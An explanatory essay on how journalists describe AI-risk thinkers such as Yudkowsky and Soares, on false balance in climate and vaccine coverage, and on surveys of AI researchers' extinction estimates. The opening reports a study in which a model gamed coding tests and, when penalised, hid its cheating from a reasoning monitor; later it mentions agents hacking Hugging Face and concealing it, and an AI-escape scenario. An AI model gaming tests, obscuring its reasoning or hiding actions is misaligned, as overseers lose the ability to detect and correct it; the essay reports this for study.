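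An experiment published by OpenAI explains the problem fairly well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed tests. The model learned to cheat, for instance by making the program quit before the tests could run, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it would. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the model's actions.

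The team then tried to fix this by penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor flagged less of it.

A researcher who works on monitoring could therefore tell a reporter that a model whose written reasoning looks innocent may be behaving well, or its training may have taught it to leave out the incriminating parts. To find out which, the reporter should ask the developer whether it penalised the content of the model's written reasoning, and how it measured cheating without relying on that text. The researcher would probably add that this model was gaming programming tests, which is very different from trying to take over the world.

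Bengio's suspicion about undetected cheating is much the same idea. A reporter who quoted him could also have called someone who had watched a model cheat in training and asked how strong the penalty had to be before the model began to hide it.

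## How does the press treat AI risk thinkers without academic credentials?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who left school after eighth grade, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and has warned for about twenty years that advanced AI would kill everyone. Transformer traces modern alignment research to his work and reports that leading researchers credit his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

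Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a software engineer at Google before he began working on AI risk. In September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with current techniques, it will pursue aims nobody meant to give it, and humanity will almost certainly not survive. The book was a bestseller, so many reporters and reviewers had to explain who the authors were.

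### Founder, researcher, guru, fan-fiction author

Outlets have described Yudkowsky in at least six ways, which give readers quite different reasons to trust or distrust him:

- Founder: Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) ran in Time with a note calling him a decision theorist (someone who studies rational choice) and "widely regarded as a founder of the field". The UK publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares uses similar words. This helps to excuse a missing degree, because nobody could have examined the founder of a field in it. But it shows only that he was early, and phrenology had founders too.
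- Researcher or expert: Business Insider called him "an AI researcher" in 2023, Latin Times preferred "an expert in artificial intelligence", and a 2025 headline in The Decoder called both men researchers. Readers will probably imagine someone who builds or tests AI systems, whereas MIRI made its name with theoretical work. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says "once an artificial intelligence researcher", which puts his research in the past.
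- Prophet, preacher or guru: The New York Times' *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025) compares him to a "doomsday preacher". Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, both chose "guru". A reader who thinks of him as a religious figure may suppose that he has followers but no argument to examine.
- Autodidact: The Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* uses this word. The New York Times profile, which an Indian newspaper reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, explains that he left school because of chronic health problems and taught himself computer science. Some readers will infer that he is brilliant and others that he has gaps in his knowledge.
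- Fan-fiction author: Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* complained in 2026 that a documentary had put "Prof. Fei-Fei Li" next to "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". This is true of Yudkowsky but leaves out everything he has done on AI.
- Writer: Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* refers to the pair as "these writers" in its headline. The word is neutral, though it invites readers to judge the book as a piece of writing, and the reviewer found it "less a manual than a polemic".

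Soares gets fewer descriptions and less colourful ones. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) identifies him in its headline by a job he left in 2014. Google is somewhat relevant because the story was about a retirement account he opened there, but his twelve years at MIRI have much more to do with whether he is right about extinction. When the news site Zeteo published his *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), its editor called him "an AI researcher" and mentioned the bestseller. Watkins credits Soares only with cutting down Yudkowsky's prose. Soares had made much the same joke, telling the New York Times that Yudkowsky wrote 300 per cent of the book and he wrote "another negative 200%".

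These examples aren't a systematic sample, but the harsher descriptions come mostly from reviews and opinion pieces. The short news reports called Yudkowsky a researcher or an expert and didn't mention his schooling. In news reports, vagueness seems to be a more common fault than harshness. "AI researcher" could describe Hinton, a graduate student or Yudkowsky, so readers can't tell from it what any of them has studied.

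Some reviewers hardly discussed the authors' standing. The Argument's review says the only question that matters about a book predicting everyone's death is whether it is correct. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the book as a "daisy chain of thought experiments", an objection that would be equally strong or weak if two professors had written the book. Judging the argument itself is the fairest approach, but a reviewer has a whole book to assess and plenty of space, while a news reporter with one quotation and six words to introduce the speaker has to rely on something other than the argument.

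### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that someone with no expertise can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the speaker, the speaker's interests and biases, and the speaker's track record. Academic degrees are only one form of the third kind.

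Arguments are the hardest kind of evidence for a layperson to use, because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether it is true. But they can notice when only one side keeps answering the other's objections. When the New York Times asked Yudkowsky whether progress in understanding the insides of AI models had changed his mind, he compared this to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. Readers can learn from this how confident he is, but not why he thinks the new research doesn't help. It would be unfair to judge him on one exchange in a profile, and Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of knowledge. Popular versions can also weaken an argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writings but "significantly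 less coherent".

Agreement from other experts looks more promising, though Goldman shows that counting heads can mislead. Suppose X is a guru and Y is a follower. When a layperson who already knows X's opinion learns that Y agrees, the odds that the claim H is true should be multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y copies everything X believes, Y is certain to agree whether or not X is right, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. For example, suppose a reader raises the probability of a claim from 10 to 18 per cent because X believes it. A hundred followers like Y would leave it at 18 per cent. One person who was twice as likely to agree with X if the claim were true as if it were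 false would raise it to 31 per cent.

This matters for Yudkowsky because so many safety researchers read him first. The New York Times profile mentions employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that his Harry Potter story inspired their choice of career. Their agreement with him is weaker evidence than agreement from the same number of people who reached his view independently. It may still be some evidence, because Goldman also counts people who accept an argument after looking for flaws in it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, goes further, arguing that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general.

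Hinton and Bengio give Yudkowsky more credible support, since they were known for their work on neural networks long before they began warning about extinction. Hinton's argument that an AI will protect itself to reach its goals is close to what Yudkowsky calls "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon all praised the book, though Goldberg's and Bannon's praise carries little weight on a technical question.

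MIRI uses this kind of support. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed the 2023 extinction statement. But the statement called for making the risk a global priority, whereas MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Bensinger and colleagues also quote Hinton giving a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50 per cent. Hinton's figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, so they aren't directly comparable with MIRI's view. A reporter can fairly write that leading scientists share Yudkowsky's concern, but would need more evidence to write that they share his near-certainty.

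Goldman treats a degree as a certificate from other experts that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Yudkowsky has no such certificate, but other people in AI have appraised him informally. Altman said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Even Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who set out to refute him in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call him the AI safety community's "central figure". These appraisals show that he is influential, but not that he is right.

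The two men seem to have somewhat weaker conflicts of interest than the executives. They have a book to sell and an organisation to maintain, so either would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. But Transformer's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky started out trying to build artificial general intelligence himself, so he gave up an earlier ambition to reach his present view. Soares told an interviewer that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for ten years because he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. That could cost him a lot if he is wrong, so it is decent evidence that he means it.

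### A track record that is hard to score

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A prediction that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. In his example, most people now can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know.

Some of Yudkowsky's predictions have been badly wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The New York Times profile adds that he used to predict the arrival of superhuman AI with mathematical precision, but now compares trading such dates to trading astrological signs. But he was warning about powerful AI when serious scientists thought the idea too far-fetched to worry about, and by 2023 some of the most eminent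 of them had signed a statement about it.

The book tells a story in which an AI escapes its lab and runs copies of itself on machines nobody is watching. In July 2026, less than a year after publication, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Soares said this publicly demonstrated parts of his argument. His argument probably deserves some credit, since anyone who had called such behaviour science fiction was wrong. But people who expect AI to cause serious but survivable trouble could have predicted the same incident, so it does little to help decide between the two views.

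Soares compares his forecast to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which he is sure who will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very difficult to test. People can judge Carlsen by his earlier games, but there is no such record for a superintelligence, and if Soares is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. A reporter could ask Soares and his critics how their predictions for the next two years differ.

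Checking the speaker may not help much, even when the evidence is available. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that this approach won't reliably give a layperson a better-justified judgment. Goldman himself was fairly modest about it, calling the position of novices "often daunting".

### Talking about a field and contributing to it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it.

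*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea partly to the years Collins spent among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about whether the project understood noise in its small prototype well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins was not a physicist and got his side of the argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he could follow Barish's technical points and reply to them. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, which suggests that Barish's confidence was justified and that someone can be fluent in a subject and still be wrong about it.

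Collins and Evans suggest, as a bold guess for others to test, that someone immersed in a field's conversation could become as fluent as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They add that this fluency would probably fade without continued contact with practitioners. Neither this fluency nor contributory expertise depends on a certificate. Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, had contributory expertise without scientific qualifications. When fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills, they knew things about grazing and rainwater that government scientists didn't, and the scientists were wrong to ignore them.

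Yudkowsky's expertise depends on the claim a reporter is quoting. He helped to work out what the alignment problem is, so he has a good claim to contributory expertise on the theory of how a capable AI's goals might go wrong. He isn't known for training large neural networks, and his expertise on how today's models behave is probably interactional at best, so a reporter should also call someone who runs experiments on them. He may have neither kind of expertise on international politics. In his Time essay he argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Soares told an interviewer that he could imagine supporting strikes on Canadian data centres in some circumstances. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* complains that the two often admit to stepping outside their expertise and then make "huge, confident recommendations" anyway, an objection much more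 useful to readers than a remark about fan fiction.

Collins and Evans would probably object to applying their terms too generously. They warn against "interactional expertise lite", in which people use the phrase to justify joining a technical debate without independently showing that they have the expertise. Collins seems stricter elsewhere. A reviewer of his 2014 book, quoted in Physics Today, says he denies specialist status to anyone outside the scientific community. Whether Yudkowsky is outside it depends on whether alignment research counts as science, which academics disagreed about for years.

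### Should the missing degree count against him?

A reporter has some good reasons to discount a thinker without credentials. Training forces people to learn what others have already found, and examiners and peer reviewers catch mistakes that friends might miss. According to Transformer, alignment researchers gave up some of these safeguards when they built their own institutions. It lists claims that the LessWrong forum has endorsed without substantiation, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". A reporter on deadline can't check such claims, and knows that many people have confidently predicted the end of the world.

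Requiring credentials wouldn't have excluded all of those people, though. The Guardian reviewer's examples of failed predictions of catastrophe include the population theory of Thomas Malthus, a Cambridge graduate and professor. The reviewer also concedes that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

Yudkowsky also couldn't have taken a degree in alignment when he started. Time dates his work on the problem to 2001, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's alignment centre about fifteen years later. This only partly excuses his lack of credentials, because he could have studied computer science or philosophy, as other people who wrote about the same dangers did, and he could have sent more of his work to journals. But academics were suspicious of the subject at the time, so reviewers might not have taken his work very seriously.

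The best argument for ignoring Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is that experts have now examined his ideas. A degree is a rough guide to whether someone's arguments are worth an expert's time, so it matters less once experts have considered them. Reporters can ask those experts what they concluded, which is more informative than noting that Yudkowsky didn't go to high school. Some, including Bengio, think the danger is serious, while others think the argument fails.

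Reporters don't apply the same test to executives. Altman dropped out of Stanford and Zuckerberg out of Harvard, but news stories usually introduce them as the heads of OpenAI and Meta. The Techdirt article that identifies Yudkowsky only by his fan fiction lists "OpenAI's Sam Altman" among the film's interviewees and doesn't mention his education. Amodei and Hassabis do have doctorates, but in biophysics and cognitive neuroscience rather than alignment.

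This is partly defensible. A chief executive's job is newsworthy because he can decide what his company builds, and long profiles of Altman do mention that he dropped out. The New York Times also included Yudkowsky's schooling in a profile, where readers expect a life story. The defence works when a reporter quotes Altman about OpenAI's plans, but not when the reporter quotes him as an authority on whether AI will cause extinction, because neither running a company nor writing about Harry Potter is a qualification in alignment.

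An introduction could instead describe the speaker's experience relevant to the claim. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, has worked on alignment outside universities since 2001, and is more pessimistic than most people who worry about AI. Altman runs a company that builds AI and has seen models that outsiders haven't, but he is not an alignment researcher.

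## What is false balance, and what did climate coverage show about it?

After describing each speaker accurately, a reporter still has to decide how many speakers of each kind to quote and how much space to give them. English-language newsrooms usually aim for balance. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) uses media scholar Robert Entman's definition, under which a balanced report presents legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides of a significant dispute and gives both sides roughly equal attention.

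Giving each side equal space works well for many stories. Suppose a council wants to close a shopping street to cars. A reporter quotes three sentences each from a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers and a parent who wants a safer walk to school. They want different things and no expert can tell them what to want, so equal treatment does readers no harm.

Suppose 50 engineers have inspected a bridge and 48 of them think it is safe. A reporter quotes one engineer who thinks it is safe and one who expects it to collapse, giving each three sentences. Both quotations are accurate, but readers will probably conclude that engineers are evenly split. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

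The reporter could instead keep both quotations and add that 48 of the 50 engineers consider the bridge safe. That would be weight-of-evidence reporting, which describes a dispute along with how much evidence and expert support each position has. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody recommends it in a passage quoted in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016). The reporter doesn't have to declare the majority right, and readers still hear from the two dissenters, who may have noticed a crack that everyone else missed.

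Margaret Sullivan, then public editor of the New York Times, defined false balance more narrowly, as giving both sides equal weight "regardless of an established truth on one side", according to Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum*. By her definition, the bridge story is falsely balanced only if the bridge is safe, which the reporter may not be able to establish before the deadline. Under the broader definition, the reporter only needs to find out what the engineers think.

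### Two counts of climate coverage

Boykoff and Boykoff searched four American newspapers, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. They left out opinion pieces and letters, which gave them 3,543 news articles, and read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming:

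| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case that it exists | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised that it exists | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised the doubts | 6.18% |

The articles in the second row, more than a third of the total, come close to weight-of-evidence reporting, and the researchers thought they matched the science best.

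In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balanced accounts dominated from 1990, which Boykoff and Boykoff attribute to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who had become prominent in the news. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists and training them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. They meant to judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

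The study judged coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC statement it cites, about a "discernible" human effect on the climate, comes from a report the researchers date to 1996. This is a weakness because a balanced article from 1991 is less convincing evidence of misreporting than one from 2001.

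Boykoff and Boykoff also classified 367 articles by how they covered action on warming, and found that 78.20 per cent gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent approaches. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory measures. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that the newspapers had described the science badly, but objected to mixing up what the science says with what ought to be done. The criticism is fair, because how fast to cut emissions depends partly on who should bear the cost, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. The 78 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of false balance.

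A count of articles also can't show that readers were misled. Inkstain's 2005 post *The Media and Climate Change* cited surveys in which the American public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

Other researchers kept citing the 2004 paper, often as evidence about current coverage. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), by McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, updated it with articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers (counting paired daily and Sunday papers as one) in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Two people independently coded each of 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 expressed a view on what causes climate change. Of those, about 90 per cent (2,397) presented people as a significant cause, under 6 per cent (150) gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 played down the human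 role or denied climate change.

The New York Times and the Washington Post were in both studies. In the later one, 6.9 per cent of the Times's articles and 3.9 per cent of the Post's were balanced, compared with more than half across the four newspapers before 2003. McAllister and colleagues also counted editorials and letters, but that probably can't explain such a large drop. They conclude that it is time to stop making blanket statements that balanced climate coverage dominates.

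The improvement was uneven. Accuracy fell to 82 per cent in 2010, after hackers had released climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia, and reached 96 per cent in 2015. Canada's National Post was accurate in 71 per cent of its articles, Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday in 72.5 per cent, and the Toronto Star in 97 per cent. The National Post and the Mail papers dismissed the human role in climate change more often than they gave it false balance. Twenty per cent of the Post's articles dismissed the human role and 9 per cent gave false balance, and the figures for the Mail papers were similar.

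Contrarians can also be prominent without false balance. UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows* lists Scott Pruitt and Rex Tillerson among the people the media used as counterpoints to climate scientists. Pruitt had run the US Environmental Protection Agency and Tillerson had been secretary of state, so reporters would have had to quote them on policy regardless of what they knew about climate science.

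The Columbia Journalism Review's *Sticking with the truth* (2013) blamed balanced reporting for helping to sustain the false claim that vaccines cause autism. According to an extract in The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013), 60 per cent of British and 49 per cent of American newspaper articles about the supposed link published from 1998 to 2006 were "balanced". But that category included articles that mentioned neither side's view, so the share that presented both must have been smaller.

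### The BBC changes its guidance

In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones of the broadcaster's science coverage. He thought the coverage was generally good but sometimes gave marginal opinions too much attention because of an overly rigid idea of impartiality. The BBC began running workshops on the problem for reporters. In 2014, as Koehler notes, the Trust stressed the importance of trying to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and telling audiences. PsyPost reported that the BBC's training warned staff that including a wide range of views could lead to false balance.

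The message didn't reach everybody. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with a man who denied it. Read refused and explained why in the Guardian, and the station replaced him with a virologist. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) opens with this example.

That September the BBC sent its journalists guidance on climate change, in which it admitted getting its coverage wrong too often. It told them they didn't need a denier to balance the debate, any more than they would invite someone to deny a football result. They could still include sceptics in discussions of how fast and severe future warming would be, or what governments should do about it.

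A newsroom can know the weight of evidence and still not broadcast it. Terzian describes research on the 2019 British election, when the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checkers established that this was untrue and said so online, but its flagship television bulletin simply set Boris Johnson's claim against Jeremy Corbyn's rebuttal, perhaps because its editors feared appearing biased.

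### What readers infer from a pair of experts

Terzian thinks readers misled by false balance may be reasoning sensibly. If someone finds an unsigned painting and the only two art historians available disagree about who painted it, it makes sense for the finder to stay undecided. Someone reading a balanced news story seems to be in the same position, but the reporter may have chosen the two experts because they disagree.

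Suppose 97 per cent of experts accept a claim and 3 per cent reject it. Two experts picked at random would disagree about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058). If experts were evenly divided, two picked at random would disagree half the time. A reader who assumes that a story's two opposing experts were picked at random will therefore think their disagreement almost nine times as likely under an even split as under a 97–3 split. But a reporter who always looks for one expert on each side would find such a pair in either case, so their disagreement is no evidence of how experts in general are divided.

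Koehler tested whether people still misjudge the balance of opinion when they can see the true tally. In three online experiments, he used ten films from a website that collects reviews, five that critics agreed were good and five they disagreed about. All participants saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review, and some also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Everyone then estimated the film's overall score out of 100.

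People who saw the conflicting excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones than those who didn't. The difference between the groups was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments, and was largest when participants had to rate every excerpt and so couldn't skip any. In points, the effect was small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the good films was 88.4 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. General impressions changed more. In the third experiment, people who saw the conflicting excerpts rated the critics' agreement at 2.53 on average, compared with 3.63 among those who saw only the tally.

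Koehler then used questions that a panel of leading American economists had answered. On one, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. On another, 38 per cent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job, 36 per cent disagreed and the rest were uncertain. Each of the 393 participants saw the percentages for one question, and some also saw a comment from an economist on each side.

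The comments made economists seem more divided, mainly on the questions where they largely agreed. They also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement on those questions to guide government policy. These effects were small too. The partial eta-squared, roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for, was 0.028 for perceived agreement and 0.019 for policy. But Koehler had given participants an exact count of what the experts thought, which made any effect harder to find, and few news stories include such a count.

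Experiments on vaccine coverage have found similar effects. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only the claims against, only the claims for, or something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. The statistical analysis suggested that believing experts were divided helped to make readers less certain. A similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), found that the balanced article also made them less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children, though such answers are only a rough guide to what they will do.

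A weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence telling readers where most experts stand, seems to do a good deal to counter false balance. In three experiments on climate change, reported in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read someone who stated the consensus. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But when participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, the drop disappeared, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus than before. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports much the same result when a message about the consensus accompanied a falsely balanced climate article.

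This is compatible with Koehler's finding that the comments influenced participants even when they had the tally. Koehler compared people who saw both with people who saw only the tally. A weight-of-evidence statement can undo most of the damage from a pair of conflicting quotations and still work slightly less well than it would on its own.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, studied televised debates and found that warning viewers about false balance beforehand helped, but inviting more scientists than deniers did not. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that stressing the scientific consensus backfires, though it may irritate some conservatives.

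### When the charge holds

People sometimes call a story falsely balanced simply because it quotes someone they disagree with. To make the accusation stick, against a story about AI risk or anything else, a critic should be able to show four things:

- The question is factual. Experts can know whether people are warming the planet. Whether to tax fuel also depends on what people value, and a reporter can reasonably give both sides of that argument equal space.
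- Somebody has measured what experts think. McAllister and colleagues cite several studies that put agreement on the human contribution to climate change at 97 per cent. Without a measurement, the critic is only guessing that one side is a small minority.
- Whoever did the measuring chose the experts without regard to their conclusions. A survey that counted only believers in a theory as experts on it would find perfect agreement. Koehler's economists came from leading universities and had varied political affiliations, and they were on the panel before anyone asked them about carbon taxes.
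- The story hides the distribution. A reporter who quotes one person from each side and says clearly that nearly all experts agree with one of them has not committed false balance, although Koehler's results suggest that some readers will still overestimate the disagreement.

Because of the second condition, the same format can be misleading in one story and fair in another. Quoting one economist from each side would badly misrepresent the panel's opinion on carbon taxes, but it would reflect the panel's opinion on the minimum wage almost accurately.

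The fourth condition is useful when the person on the weaker side is too important to leave out. In September 2025 President Trump warned pregnant women against taking paracetamol (acetaminophen). A medical review, *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, accuses the media of presenting his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. Reporters could hardly have ignored a president's medical advice, but they could have told readers how little evidence supported it. The review praises a Nature article that quoted several independent experts on that point.

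Reporters can also make the opposite mistake and report more agreement than exists. Gustafson and Rice (2019) cite research showing that journalists often make scientific findings sound more certain than they are, sometimes to keep things simple for readers. A newsroom anxious to avoid false balance may be especially prone to this, since dropping the dissenter is easier than finding out how many dissenters there are. Experts can add to the problem by claiming a consensus they don't have. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column on risk communication, advises experts who lack a consensus to acknowledge the uncertainty instead of settling into "dueling Ph.D.s".

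Koehler's panel was also asked whether information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant American wages. Forty per cent of the economists agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 35 per cent were uncertain. A headline saying that economists blame automation would wrongly imply that most of them did, and a story quoting one economist from each side would leave out the third of the panel who were uncertain.

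## Do one-against-one AI risk stories misreport what researchers believe?

Koehler could tell which pairs of economists were misleading because the panel had already voted. AI researchers have answered surveys about extinction, so a critic can do a similar check on a story that quotes one person who warns of it and one who dismisses it. But the survey answers are harder to use than the economists' votes because many are probabilities and they vary enormously.

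### The survey behind the "5 per cent" headlines

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

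The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions of the question, and each person saw only one:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
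| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Yet its median is twice as high. Other answers depended even more on wording. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance at every occupation until 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues take such results as a sign that even the combined answers aren't an accurate guide to the future.

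The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. But when asked to assume that machines will one day do everything better than people, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

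According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all said roughly that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording makes the median answer sound like a figure the researchers had agreed on. It also leaves out that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The omission matters because, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, its leader Katja Grace concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

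### What the critics say

Some critics distrust the survey because AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine better than people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

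Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on good and bad outcomes, but none of the three versions in the table contains that assumption. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because a researcher who writes "5 per cent" without any mechanism in mind has reported a level of worry more than a forecast.

Grace replies mainly to the suspicion that worried people were keener to respond. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who started answering finished, so few people quit in protest. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was also 5 per cent. In the journal version, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most of the groups they checked had responded at similar rates.

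This is decent evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the median. It can't rule out that the 85 per cent who never responded think differently, and the mean is more vulnerable than the median because a few extra people answering 90 per cent would raise it. As for the funding, AI Impacts says it spent about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias, which suggests it wasn't trying to skew the results. Scientific American's headline goes further than its article, in which critics give reasons to doubt the answers but nobody shows that they were too high.

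### Newer surveys ask different questions

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted the written replies by subject. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation, while existential risk got 3.4 per cent.

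The UCL team presents this as a corrective to talk of extinction, and Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked researchers for only one worry, and they may have others. Only 4 per cent named privacy, yet when the same researchers chose harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among their top three. Somebody who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, so the 3 per cent and the 5 per cent don't contradict each other. A reporter could fairly use the UCL figure to show that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main worry, but not to show that they dismiss it.

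Karanam herself says the 3 per cent figure is incomplete, since another group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers on alignment and control (4 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent) would bring the total to at most 8.4 per cent.

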